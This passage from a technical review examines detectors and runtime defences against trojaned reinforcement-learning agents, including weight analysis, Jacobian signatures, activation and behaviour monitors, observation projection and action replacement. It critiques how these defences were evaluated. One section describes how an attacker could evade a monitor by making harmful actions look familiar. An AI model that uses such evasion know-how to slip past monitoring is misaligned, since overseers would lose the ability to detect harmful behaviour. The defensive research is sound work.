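| 11 | image classifier | – | 0.99 |
| 12 | malware classifier | 0.99 | – |
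| 13 | object detector | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14 | agent (Lavaworld) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | question-answering language model | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16 | agent (Randomised Lavaworld) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17 | malware classifier | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | malware classifier | 0.72 | – |

The language models in round 15 only pick out answers from a given text. They are much smaller than the chat models in the programme's last rounds, which had up to 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex networks. ICSI found, using one dataset and one type of trigger, that detection became less accurate as the networks grew. One possible reason is that a large network can spread a trojan over many tiny changes. Another is that more weights give the detector more features to consider but no more examples to learn from.

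The two lava rounds fit this pattern, since both detectors did worse on the agents with larger networks. The trigger also changed between the rounds, so size may not be the cause. Still, an agent that processes camera images would usually need a bigger network than a Lavaworld agent, and the near-perfect Lavaworld scores are probably a poor guide to how well weight analysis would work on it.

### A trojaned agent's reaction to clean observations

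Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, examine how an agent weighs up each part of an ordinary observation. They measure how much a small change in one input would alter the agent's preferences. If x_j is the j-th number in the observation and z_i is the score that the network gives to action i before converting the scores to probabilities, the measurement is the derivative

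$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}$$

A table of such derivatives is called a Jacobian. A Lavaworld observation has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, so an agent with three actions would have 441 derivatives for each state. The detector also uses the derivatives of the value function's estimate, which add 147 more.

A normally trained agent should have learned to avoid lava. If the derivative of the "move forward" score with respect to the lava ahead is −2, raising that input by 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.2. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the trojaned agent had no such negative derivatives to keep it away from the lava, even though no trigger was present. This is probably because a single network has to learn both to avoid lava and to enter it for the attacker's false rewards. BIRD uses the effects of false rewards to search for a trigger, while Acharya and colleagues look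 for side effects in clean observations.

To use the detector, the defender runs the suspect agent in a clean environment, records a set of states, and computes the derivatives and the entropy of the action probabilities for each one. A second network processes each state separately, pools the results so that the order of the states doesn't matter, and returns the probability that the agent is trojaned. Like the weight detectors, this network learns from labelled agents, but the defender also needs a supply of clean states and has to run the agent.

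With enough clean states from long episodes, the detector had an AUROC of 0.99 in Lavaworld. It still scored 0.98 in Randomised Lavaworld without any tuning for that round. SRI, whose researchers worked on the method, later had an AUROC of 1.00 in both rounds, with cross-entropies of 0.11 and 0.06. Reese and colleagues list those scores under trigger reconstruction, but Acharya and colleagues' method doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

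The second round was a natural transfer test. According to Majurski (2023), in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, competitors at first received only one example model, and NIST planned to release more when scores stopped improving. A detector that learns from labelled agents can't learn much from one. Acharya and colleagues' transfer result comes from the first revision of that round, so it probably shows what the Lavaworld detector could do with almost no new examples.

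The position of the lava, the size of the networks and the trigger all changed between the rounds, with the trigger going from an impossible observation to a natural one. But the harmful behaviour in both rounds was walking into lava, and the clearest sign of the trojan was a missing aversion to lava. An agent trained to choose the wrong object in Colorful Memory has no lava to avoid, so a detector would have to find some other difference between its derivatives and a clean agent's. Acharya and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a detector can cope with a new trigger, but little evidence that it can cope with a new kind of harm.

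### Many models from one process

The main objection to these detectors is that they all learn from collections of models that one group trained in one way. A buyer with a single suspect driving policy has no such collection, and building one would mean training dozens or hundreds of driving policies, half of them trojaned. A buyer who could do that would have little need to download a policy, since they could train their own.

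A detector may also learn features of the training process unrelated to trojans. In the example with two weights, suppose another supplier trains its agents for longer, which raises the second weight by 0.5 in every agent. The two clean agents get probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73, so the detector flags both. Its AUROC on the new supplier's agents is still 1, because the trojaned ones score even higher, but its cross-entropy is 1.09, much worse than guessing. Someone who buys a single agent can't compare it with the supplier's other agents and sees only the wrong probability.

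The object-detection rounds suggest that this happens in practice. Round 10 used one dataset and two types of network, and the linear detector had an AUROC of 0.96. Round 13 used several datasets and a wider range of networks, and the detector's AUROC fell to 0.52, about chance. A Purdue-led team's trigger search scored 0.96 and 0.93 in the same two rounds. The search examines what a particular model does and depends less on what other models look like, which would explain why its score fell less. Round 13 also had fewer training models, 121 instead of 144, but that small difference is unlikely to explain the linear detector's fall.

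Reese and colleagues tested the same objection on three rounds of image classifiers by running detectors from each round on models from the other two. One team's third-round detector did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third, so wider generalisation was possible. In the fourth round, detectors often scored better on the public training models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set. The teams had therefore overfitted to the training models, but apparently not to the test set.

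A change of trigger alone seems easier to handle. With small classifiers of clothing images, the linear detector with sorted weights reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 even when it had learned from trojans with a different trigger (a checkerboard instead of a watermark, or the reverse). It needed only 20 training models to score above 0.95. The classifiers' task and training process stayed the same, as they largely did in the transfer test on agents.

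NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset in question and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". Scores for agents call for further caution because the trojaned agents in Lavaworld trained on altered observations, while clean agents had no reason to see any. A detector could score perfectly by recognising the effects of training on altered observations, whether or not they came with harmful rewards. A good control would be a set of agents that saw the same altered observations but earned normal rewards. If the detector flagged those too, it would be detecting the altered observations and not the trojan.

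Like F1 scores, the detectors' probabilities depend on the share of trojaned models, and a detector trained on TrojAI's even mix will give probabilities suited to a similar mix. If one downloaded agent in a hundred is trojaned, evidence that justifies a probability of 0.73 in an evenly split test justifies less than 0.03. A defender can correct for this only with a reasonable guess at the true share, which nobody has measured for agents.

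A high probability also doesn't identify what is wrong with an agent, so the buyer has no trigger to show the supplier or use to retrain the network. An attacker who knows the method can try to keep the weights looking normal. Because a trained weight detector takes only seconds per model, Reese and colleagues suggest using it to screen models before a slower trigger search. This could suit an organisation that receives many similar agents and has the resources to build a labelled collection once. The trigger search could then clear clean agents that the detector had wrongly flagged, but it would never examine a trojaned agent that had passed the screening.

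## Can a triggered step be recognised while the agent is running?

A trojaned agent can pass every check before deployment and still cause harm when it meets its trigger, so a defender can also watch the agent while it runs. A triggered agent can fail after as few as seven harmful steps, so a useful detector has to decide before then whether to raise an alarm, without knowing how the episode will end.

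STRIP raises such alarms by blending observations, but it is poorly suited to anything but targeted patch attacks. The detectors below instead learn what normal operation looks like from runs in a clean environment. They differ in what they monitor and therefore in how much access to the agent they require.

### Neurons outside their usual range

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) describes in full the experiment that the Bentham's Gaze post summarises. The trigger is a plus sign of lava, formed when a strip of three lava squares crosses the lava wall between the agent and its goal. In training, the attacker rewarded the agent for walking into the lava there, much as the game rewards it for reaching the goal. After 60 million frames of training, the trojaned agent and a normally trained one both succeeded in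 about 95% of trigger-free episodes.

Vyas and colleagues recorded 256 neurons in the policy network while the agent had either the goal or the plus sign in view. Both had led to a reward in training, so neurons that only registered a coming reward would respond to both alike. Some neurons responded quite differently to the two. Others differed so little that the difference could be statistically significant only in a large sample, and this one had more than 3,000 recordings for each object.

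To build the detector, Vyas and colleagues recorded 64 of the neurons during 10,000 trigger-free episodes and set a lower and an upper limit for each. In the best version, the limits were the 2nd and 98th percentiles. Each neuron is therefore outside its limits 4% of the time in clean play, so two or three of the 64 are out of range on an average step. The detector counts these out-of-range values and flags the episode if the count passes a threshold. The best version flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones, an F1 score of 0.94. The paper's introduction gives the highest AUROC as 0.96, but its results section gives it as 0.98.

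These detections apply to whole episodes rather than individual steps. Some of the thresholds were higher than 64, so the count presumably covers several steps. A live version could flag the trigger as soon as the count passes the threshold, but Vyas and colleagues don't report whether the count does so before the agent reaches the lava. Their 1,000 triggered episodes supplied 3,219 recordings, which suggests that the trigger was in view for only about three steps per episode.

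Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of limits with 80 thresholds each and reported the best of the 720 combinations, which they chose partly using triggered episodes that a real defender wouldn't have. This probably inflates the result only a little, because most of the nine pairs had an AUROC above 0.95 and a defender can set the threshold from clean episodes alone. The choice of the 64 neurons is more of a concern, since they don't explain it. If they picked neurons that reacted to the plus sign, they built some knowledge of the trigger into the detector.

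All the detection figures also come from one trojaned agent and one trigger. A useful control would be to show the plus sign to the normally trained agent. If that agent's neurons also left their usual range, the detector would be reacting to a rare arrangement of lava rather than to the trojan. It would still catch this trigger, but it would probably also raise false alarms at rare, harmless sights, and a driving agent sees many of those.

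### Steps that look unfamiliar

Guo and Huang's detector, PolicyGuard, monitors only the agent's observations and actions, so it does not need access to the network. It fits a Gaussian process to clean episodes. With each prediction, the Gaussian process returns a posterior variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction remains given the training data. This variance is small for a step that resembles many steps in those episodes and large for a step unlike any of them. PolicyGuard ignores the prediction and uses the variance as its alarm score.

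The model is EDGE, which SHINE uses to find the steps that best explain a failure. Guo and Huang train it on 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. Its recurrent network's summary of the episode so far is a list of numbers h, and the similarity of two such lists is

$$k(h, h') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h - h' \rVert^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

where b sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Comparing each new step with up to four million recorded ones would be too slow, so the model learns a set of at most 600 representative points, Z. In terms of these, the variance at a new step x is

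$$U(x) = K_{xx} - K_{xZ} K_{ZZ}^{-1} K_{Zx} + K_{xZ} K_{ZZ}^{-1}\, \Sigma\, K_{ZZ}^{-1} K_{Zx}$$

K_xx is the model's uncertainty before it is given any data, which is 1 for this measure of similarity. K_xZ holds the similarities between the new step and the representative points, and K_ZZ holds those among the points. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that nearby points remove. The third adds some back because the model's values at those points are themselves uncertain, with covariance Σ.

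With a single representative point and Σ = 0.1, the formula for the variance reduces to 1 − 0.9k², where k is the step's similarity to that point. A step b/2 away from the point has a similarity of 0.88 and a variance of 0.30. At a distance of 2b, the similarity falls to 0.14 and the variance rises to 0.98.

EDGE compares whole episodes as well as single steps, and it summarises an episode from the recurrent network's state after the last step. At step 60 of a 200-step episode, the other 140 steps haven't happened yet. SHINE has to wait until the episode is over, but Guo and Huang build pseudo trajectories, each made of the 60 real steps followed by steps 61 to 200 of a recorded episode. They compute the variance at step 60 in many pseudo trajectories and average the middle half of the results, so that a few poor matches between real and recorded steps don't distort the score. Accuracy fell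 when they used fewer than 64 pseudo trajectories.

Guo and Huang also give a proof that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean ones. They assume that triggered steps lie farther from the representative points, which is what a sceptic would doubt. The proof has a gap too, because if two representative points are close together, a step slightly farther from both can have the lower variance. The support for the method therefore comes from its test results, given here as AUROCs for single steps.

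| Game | STRIP | SHINE | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuard, trojan written as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| Breakout | 0.904 | 0.817 | 0.869 | 0.878 |
| Space Invaders | 0.917 | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| Run to Goal, ants | – | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.827 |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | – | 0.789 | 0.895 | 0.904 |
| You Shall Not Pass | – | 0.802 | 0.896 | 0.901 |
| Sumo | – | 0.816 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

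For learned trojans, PolicyGuard averages 0.856 against observation patches and 0.859 against opponent actions. It also detects the explicit-rule trojans in the last column, which defeat STRIP, because it depends on what the agent does rather than how the network produces that behaviour. Guo and Huang took triggered steps only from the first four after activation, so the scores measure early detection.

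The clean half of the test is less convincing. Guo and Huang drew their 10,000 test steps evenly from benign and trojaned policies, but a defender has to separate one agent's triggered steps from that same agent's ordinary steps. If trojaned agents play a little differently even without a trigger, that difference improves the detector's score on this test. Guo and Huang also trained the model on episodes from policies other than the ones they tested, although the method as described learns from the suspect agent's own clean runs. A better test would fit the model to one trojaned agent and compare that agent's triggered and untriggered steps.

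The result for ants is uncertain too. In a separate test with triggers of 5 to 20 steps, Guo and Huang report AUROCs above 0.85 for ants at every length, compared with 0.766 in the table, and they don't explain the difference. Patch sizes from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels gave similar results. Random noise in the observations didn't reduce accuracy at magnitudes below 0.2 but reduced it sharply above that, especially in the MuJoCo games. Real sensors are noisy, and Guo and Huang acknowledge that they tested only in simulators.

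### An attacker who knows about the detector

An attacker could choose harmful actions that look familiar. For the humanoid race and You Shall Not Pass, Guo and Huang added noise to the victim's normal actions until their variance matched the typical clean value of about 0.035. They then trained the agent to take those actions after a trigger. With up to 40% of the training data poisoned, the agent didn't learn the trojan. At higher rates it did, but it then played much worse without the trigger, and the variance of its triggered steps rose well above the clean level.

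For patch attacks, Guo and Huang searched for a patch that minimised the variance under an existing model, then trained a trojan to respond to it. A model refitted afterwards still had an AUROC of 0.837 in Breakout, compared with 0.869 for an ordinary patch. They suggest that the patch worked only against the old model, and that harmful actions soon lead to unfamiliar observations.

Both attacks fix the actions or the patch before training the agent. A more determined attacker could penalise high variance throughout training, using several models so that the result would be less specific to any one of them. Guo and Huang's tests therefore rule out only the simplest ways to evade the detector.

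### Drifting action probabilities

Yu and colleagues monitor the probability that the agent assigns to each action. Their detector, BehaviorGuard, first records the mean μ_k and the standard deviation σ_k of action k's probability over clean runs. The drift score of step t is then

$$D_t = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \cdots + z_K^2}{2}, \qquad z_k = \frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where K is the number of actions, p_k is the probability of action k at step t, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

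Suppose a Breakout agent gives each of its four actions an average probability of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If a trigger raises "left" to 0.97 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others, the drift score is 15.4. A milder shift, to 0.55 for "left" and 0.15 for each of the others, scores 2.7. The average score over the clean runs used to compute these statistics is always half the number of actions, which is 2 here.

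The score doesn't depend on what is on the screen, so an ordinary confident move also counts as drift. If an agent always gives one action a probability of 1, and chooses each of the four actions a quarter of the time, each action's probability has a standard deviation of 0.43 and every step scores exactly 2, triggered or not. The drift score works better for agents that usually spread probability across several actions, or for triggers that force an action the agent rarely chooses.

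To judge a whole run, Yu and colleagues combine the average drift score with a tail statistic, the share of steps whose drift scores are unusual. They estimate the density f̂ of the scores, which amounts to a smoothed histogram, and set a cut-off τ_tail at the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs:

$$\text{tail} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(D_t) < \tau_{\text{tail}}\big]$$

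If 60 of a run's 400 steps fall below the cut-off, the tail statistic is 0.15, compared with about 0.05 in clean play. The detector converts the average score and the tail statistic into standard deviations above their clean averages, adds them and divides by √2. It flags the run if the result is above the 95th percentile for clean runs, so by design it flags 5% of clean runs. The published algorithm estimates the density from the run under test. If a trigger stays on for most of that run, its scores are therefore common, and the tail statistic can miss it. Detection then depends on the average score.

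In the four Atari games, the AUROC was above 0.90. Detection was harder in two-player games, where a clean agent's drift scores vary widely because it reacts to its opponent. Trojaned agents' scores there were unusually concentrated rather than spread out. Yu and colleagues added a third quantity to the detector, the average change in density from one step to the next, and tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game. Across three games, the full detector had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 and caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Without the third quantity, the AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.84 and the detector caught 45% to 52%.

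It is unclear how BehaviorGuard computed these scores, because the formula needs a list of actions with a probability for each, and the bodies in these games have continuous joint controls. Yu and colleagues report results for continuous actions but also name them as future work for the method.

### Whose clean runs set the baseline?

Yu and colleagues don't say which policy supplied the clean statistics. Their defender has only the suspect policy and takes the statistics from "clean executions", which are a limited number of offline interactions or old logs. Presumably the defender runs the suspect policy in a clean environment and uses its behaviour there as the baseline, which is enough to notice a trigger later.

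Comparing an agent with its own clean runs isn't enough to support Yu and colleagues' broader claim that trojaned policies drift even when no trigger is present. With that baseline, an agent's average score in clean play is half the number of actions, whether or not it has a trojan. Drift without a trigger shows up only in comparison with a trusted policy, and Yu and colleagues' plots of this drift compare trojaned policies with separate clean ones. If the detection tests also used trusted policies as the baseline, their results overstate what a defender without one could achieve.

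### Five flags in a row

During play, BehaviorGuard flags any step whose drift score is above the 95th percentile of clean scores. It steps in only after five flags in a row, when it starts replacing some of the agent's actions. If clean steps were flagged independently of each other, the chance that any given five steps all had flags would be

$$0.05^5 \approx 0.00000031$$

or about 3 in 10 million. In episodes of 2,000 steps, that would mean one false alarm in about 1,600 episodes.

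In practice, flags are correlated because consecutive Breakout frames are nearly identical, so an agent that confidently moves left on one frame will often do the same on the next. Suppose that 80% of flags on clean steps are followed by another flag. The chance that five given clean steps are all flagged is then 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%, which is about 65,000 times higher than if flags were independent. A 2,000-step episode would contain about eight separate false alarms. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the five-step rule raises a false alarm, though it didn't lower their agents' clean returns.

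The rule also delays the alarm. If a triggered Atari agent needs at least seven harmful steps to fail, an alarm on the fifth may leave only two steps to act. Yu and colleagues found that windows of intermediate length worked best, because short ones raised alarms over harmless fluctuations and long ones raised them too late.

A defender who counts false alarms per run doesn't have to guess how flags cluster. *TMT* (2026) does this for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. Its detector records the highest score in each clean run of the suspect policy and sets its alarm thresholds from those values. The scores come from the policy's internal activations. One network learns what the representations of ordinary inputs look like, and another learns to predict how the activations change from one layer to the next. A large error from either network raises the alarm.

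The detector learned from clean runs of three simulated tasks and then monitored the robot on new tasks. It caught 100%, 83.4% and 73.6% of triggered runs under three attacks, with false alarms on 0.57%, 8.57% and 0% of clean runs. The 8.57% false alarm rate suggests that thresholds set on familiar tasks can be too low for new ones. The detector selects which layer to monitor after catching a triggered run on a familiar task, so these results apply only to a defender who has already encountered the trojan once.

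### When triggers are rare

An AUROC of about 0.86 is roughly what a detector has if it catches 80% of triggered steps and raises false alarms on 20% of normal ones. If one step in 100 is triggered, 10,000 steps include 100 triggered ones, of which the detector catches 80. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 normal steps. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 1980} \approx 3.9\%$$

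so about 24 out of 25 alarms are false. The next table repeats the calculation with measured rates. Guo and Huang's come from a test against Q-Inception, a newer patch attack, and the others from the results above.

| Detector and test | Counted by | Caught | False alarms | Correct alarms if 1 in 100 is triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Huang, Pong | step | 75% | 10.1% | 7% |
| Guo and Huang, Breakout | step | 80% | 9.7% | 8% |
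| *TMT*, attack with most false alarms | run | 83% | 8.6% | 9% |
| Vyas and colleagues, lava grid | episode | 92% | 3% | 24% |
| Yu and colleagues, You Shall Not Pass | episode | 92% | 1% | 48% |

The first two rows aren't comparable with the rest, because one triggered step in 100 is a different assumption from one triggered episode in 100. One in 100 is also generous to the detector, since an attacker might show the trigger only once in months of use. At any of the rates in the table, nearly every alarm would then be false.

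The false-alarm rate a defender can accept depends on what follows an alarm. The Bentham's Gaze post suggests that a self-driving car could hand control to the driver. If the car made ten decisions a second and the detector had a false-alarm rate of 10% per step, the driver would get one false alarm a second on average. One an hour would require a rate of 1 in 36,000 steps. Guo and Huang's main test, with about 5,000 clean steps, is too small to measure a rate that low.

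## Can a running agent be protected without changing its weights?

A self-driving car can hand control to its driver after an alarm, but most agents have nobody to take over. The four defences in this section keep the agent running without changing its weights. Two of them alter what the agent observes, so that the trigger doesn't reach the network intact. The other two don't block the trigger, but they replace some of the actions the agent chooses.

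### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to remove triggers without knowing what they look like. The method relies on the fact that ordinary observations vary in fewer ways than they could. In an Atari game, for example, some pixels never change and others always change together.

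The defender first runs the suspect policy in a clean environment and collects n observations, each a list of D numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then finds D perpendicular directions u₁ to u_D and a value λ_i for each one, which measures how much the clean observations vary along it. The defender keeps the d directions with the largest values. Together they form the safe subspace, and the agent sees only the part of each new observation s that lies in it:

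$$\hat s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (u_i \cdot s)\, u_i$$

Suppose an observation has two numbers, and the clean observations are (4, 3), (8, 6), (−4, −3) and (−8, −6). They all lie on a line in the direction u = (0.8, 0.6). The variance is 62.5 along the line and 0 across it, so the defender keeps only the direction u. The attacker adds the trigger (−3, 4) to the observation (4, 3), which makes it (1, 7). The defender projects (1, 7) onto u by computing 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5, and gets back the original observation, 5u = (4, 3).

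The trigger disappears completely because it is perpendicular to the line. A trigger of (0, 5) would change the observation to (4, 8), which the projection would map to (6.4, 4.8). That removes part of the trigger, but the agent still receives the wrong observation instead of (4, 3).

### What the theorem promises

Bharti and colleagues prove that the protected agent plays almost as well as the best possible policy, even with the trigger present. They assume that the trojaned policy plays optimally in the clean environment, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and three further things:

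- Clean observations stay within a fixed bound along the discarded directions, and extreme values are rare everywhere. The constant K measures how rare.
- The policy is smooth. If an observation moves by a distance x, the action probabilities change by at most Lx in total.
- The attacker adds triggers only along the discarded directions, and the altered observations have an average length of at most B.

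The attacker may choose a different trigger at each step, depending on everything that has happened so far. The theorem therefore covers patches that move or appear in sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in return is at most

$$V^* - V_{\text{protected}} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} + \varepsilon$$

provided that the number of clean observations satisfies

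$$n \ge \frac{C\,d\,B^2L^2K^4\lVert\Sigma\rVert^2}{g^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\left(D+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean observations, g is the gap λ_d − λ_{d+1} between the last direction kept and the first one discarded, and C is a fixed constant.

The proof splits the loss into three parts. The first is the harm projection does in clean play, because the discarded directions may hold a little useful information. This gives the square-root term, which more data cannot reduce. The second is the difference between clean and triggered play under a perfect projection, which is zero because the projection removes the trigger. The third is the error ε from estimating the directions from a limited sample, which the defender can make arbitrarily small with enough data.

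The guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that lies partly inside the safe subspace, and Vyas and colleagues found that their missing-tile trigger in Breakout survived projection. It also doesn't cover an opponent's movements, which change the real state of the game, and it gives no method for choosing d.

The theorem can also require very small discarded variances and a very large clean sample. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, while the square-root term has a multiplier of 10,000L. If L is 1, the discarded variances must add up to less than 0.0001 for the theorem to guarantee anything. In their abstract, Bharti and colleagues give the sample requirement as on the order of D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which omits several factors. With D = 32, d = 24, ε = 10, δ = 0.05 and every unknown constant set to 1, the full formula gives about 860 million clean observations.

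### Dead bytes and dead pixels

The experiments needed far fewer clean observations. In one, the agent plays Atari's Boxing and observes 32 bytes of the game's memory instead of the screen. One byte is unused and always zero, and the attacker sets it to 255 as the trigger. The trojaned agent then walks up to its opponent and gets hit repeatedly. In the other experiment, the agent plays Breakout, and a 6 × 6 pixel square makes it stop moving. In both games, the protected agent recovered its clean performance with the trigger present. It needed at most 24 clean observations in Boxing and 36,864 in Breakout.

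The Boxing result follows from the unused byte being zero in every clean observation, so a projection built from even one of them deletes the trigger exactly. More observations help only by keeping the projection from deleting information the agent needs. The clean observations vary in 24 directions, and 24 observations can be enough to find them all.

In Breakout, four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels make 28,224 numbers, and the safe subspace has about 20,000 dimensions. Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with a value of at least 10⁻¹⁰, so the projection discards only directions in which clean play hardly varies. The method most easily removes triggers in parts of the picture that never change during clean play.

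In both games, the protected agent did worse when d was too small, because the projection removed useful information, and when d was too large, because it no longer removed the trigger. Bharti and colleagues chose d just before a sharp drop in the values, but other environments may not have one.

The projection is also slow for images. Written as a single matrix, it has about 800 million entries for Breakout, and the agent has to apply it at every step. Yu and colleagues measured 77 minutes for 1,000 Atari episodes with projection and 14 minutes without it.

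The part of an observation that the projection removes can also serve as an alarm. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the method to mobile network controllers, raises an alert when the distance between the original and projected observations exceeds a threshold. Both the alarm and the projection become less effective as more of the trigger lies inside the safe subspace.

### Replacing a suspicious observation with a prediction

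Since a patch leaves the real state unchanged, a defender who knows the previous state and the agent's last action can predict what the agent should be seeing now. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, a third team led by a Chen, build a defence called RTS on this idea. A small network T learns from 50,000 clean steps to predict the next state:

$$\hat s_t = T(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

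If the distance between the prediction and the incoming observation exceeds a threshold h, the agent acts on the prediction instead.

A prediction that is nearly right can still lead to a very different action, because small changes to a network's input can have large effects. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss, which compares the action the policy takes on the predicted state with the action it took on the real one:

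$$\lVert s_t - \hat s_t \rVert + \lVert a_t - \pi(\hat s_t) \rVert$$

They tested RTS on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using versions of the agent saved at two points in training. The attacker showed the trigger on either one step or two consecutive steps in every twenty. The table gives average scores.

| | After 500,000 training steps | After 800,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,523 | 2,994 |
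| One-step trigger, no defence | 1,247 | 998 |
| … predictor trained on states only | 1,526 | 2,214 |
| … predictor trained on states and actions | 1,516 | 3,113 |
| Two-step trigger, no defence | 112 | 64 |
| … predictor trained on states only | 113 | 679 |
| … predictor trained on states and actions | 1,341 | 3,085 |

The action term made the predicted states less accurate. For the earlier agent, their average distance from the real states rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the average distance between the resulting actions fell from 0.35 to 0.08. The scores show that matching the actions matters more than matching the states. Chen and colleagues' main result is a loss of only 1.41%, but this is an average over all four attacks with the better predictor, and it includes a 12% loss for the earlier agent under the two-step trigger.

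Two consecutive triggered steps are harder to handle than one because the second prediction has to start from the first prediction, including its error, instead of a real observation. Suppose each step increases the existing error by half and each prediction adds another 0.3. The total error is 0.75 after two steps, about 4 after five and about 34 after ten. Chen and colleagues stopped at two consecutive steps, while TrojDRL's Breakout agents took an average of 20 or more steps to lose a life.

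Large prediction errors could also persist after the attack ends. Once the prediction has drifted more than h from the real state, RTS rejects genuine observations too and bases its next prediction on the inaccurate one. A false alarm could start the same process, though a single prediction with an error of 0.3 will usually do little harm. Raising the threshold h makes this process less likely but lets larger triggers through.

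### Replacing actions by the clock

BehaviorGuard raises an alarm after five flagged steps in a row, then corrects the agent's actions rather than its observations. Yu and colleagues store the most common action at each time step across clean runs. After an alarm, BehaviorGuard uses the stored action half the time and the agent's own action otherwise. If an episode outlasts the stored list, the list repeats.

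The next table gives performance without the trigger, then with it.

| Game | No defence | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score | 445 → 33 | 465 → 518 |
| Space Invaders, score | 722 → 114 | 775 → 783 |
| Seaquest, score | 1,663 → 141 | 1,673 → 1,656 |
| Pong, score | 16.9 → 2.1 | 18.5 → 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass, wins | 48.7% → 18.3% | 51.0% → 47.8% |
| Sumo (humanoids), wins | 33.0% → 15.9% | 33.3% → 36.6% |
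| Run to Goal (ants), wins | 49.9% → 18.8% | 49.4% → 49.7% |
| QMIX team, wins | 99.1% → 21.9% | 98.5% → 96.9% |
| COMA team, wins | 95.1% → 35.7% | 95.3% → 94.2% |

These results are excellent, but it is hard to see why the method achieves them, because the stored action for step 300 depends only on the step number. If the ball is on the other side of the screen from where it usually was at step 300, the stored action moves the paddle the wrong way.

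One possible explanation is that an Atari game with no added randomness plays out identically if the player makes the same moves, so good moves recorded in an earlier game would still be good. However, the trojaned agent makes at least four suspicious moves before the first replacement and still chooses half the actions afterwards. Each of its moves can take the game further from the recording. Undefended clean scores in Breakout also had a standard deviation of 125, which suggests that the games were not identical, although some of that spread may come from differences between the policies Yu and colleagues tested.

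Another possibility is that replacing actions helps simply by interrupting the harmful sequence. If an agent needs seven harmful actions in a row to fail, replacing each one with probability 1/2 leaves a given run of seven intact only once in 128 times. If this explanation is right, random actions should work nearly as well as stored ones. It is more plausible for Breakout than for a humanoid, which has to adjust its joints constantly to stay upright and would probably stumble if given joint settings from the same moment of another match.

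Yu and colleagues tested different replacement probabilities and found limited recovery at 0, a clear improvement between 0.25 and 0.5, and little extra benefit above that. These results fit either explanation. A better test would shift the stored list by 100 steps or start each game after a random delay. The recording would be irrelevant if the scores stayed high, but if they fell sharply, the defence would be of little use outside repeatable games. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or other changes in the environment may require a new baseline.

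### Planning a safer move

Plan2Cleanse chooses its replacement from the present state, by trying out actions in a simulator. It depends on the triggers that its tree search found before deployment. During play, it checks whether the opponent's latest action falls into a region around one of those triggers. If it does, the defence works out a new move:

1. It copies the current state of the game into the simulator and plays a few steps ahead, hundreds of times over.
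2. In the first steps of each trial, it adds small random changes to the actions the trojaned policy would choose. The policy then plays the remaining steps unaltered.
3. It adds up the agent's discounted rewards in each trial and executes the first action with the highest estimated return.

The policy's original action stays among the candidates, so the planner keeps it unless another action does better in simulation. In two-player games, Chen and colleagues intend the planner to start before the opponent has completed the trigger.

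In the humanoid race, planning raised the agent's winning rate from 34.7% to 53.3% when the trojan was triggered. A benign agent won only 47.0% of the time, so some of the gain may come from planning itself rather than from countering the trojan. Giving the benign agent the same planner would show how much. Ants with planning won only 31.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for ants retrained with PolicyCleanse. In the mobile network, the average data rate stayed above 11.5 gigabytes per second with trojans that reacted sometimes or rarely, close to the benign policy's 12.1.

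Chen and colleagues also tested patch triggers that appeared on 20% to 25% of steps. They ended each game of Pong after the first point, so scores lie between −1 and 1. Planning raised the Pong score from 0.03 to 0.95, compared with 1.00 in clean play. In Breakout, where games lasted at most 550 steps, it raised the score from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 in clean play. Recovery was weaker for larger patches. With a 5 × 5 square in Pong, the agent scored 0.75 with planning.

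Each protected move in either MuJoCo race takes 500 trials of four steps, or 2,000 simulated steps. (The paper's appendix lists five steps per trial, which would make 2,500.) A robot that makes 20 moves a second would need to simulate 40,000 steps a second and run the policy at each one. Pong takes 1,000 simulated steps per move and Breakout 600. The network controller takes only 50, which ran in 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. Such controllers have between 10 milliseconds and a second to respond.

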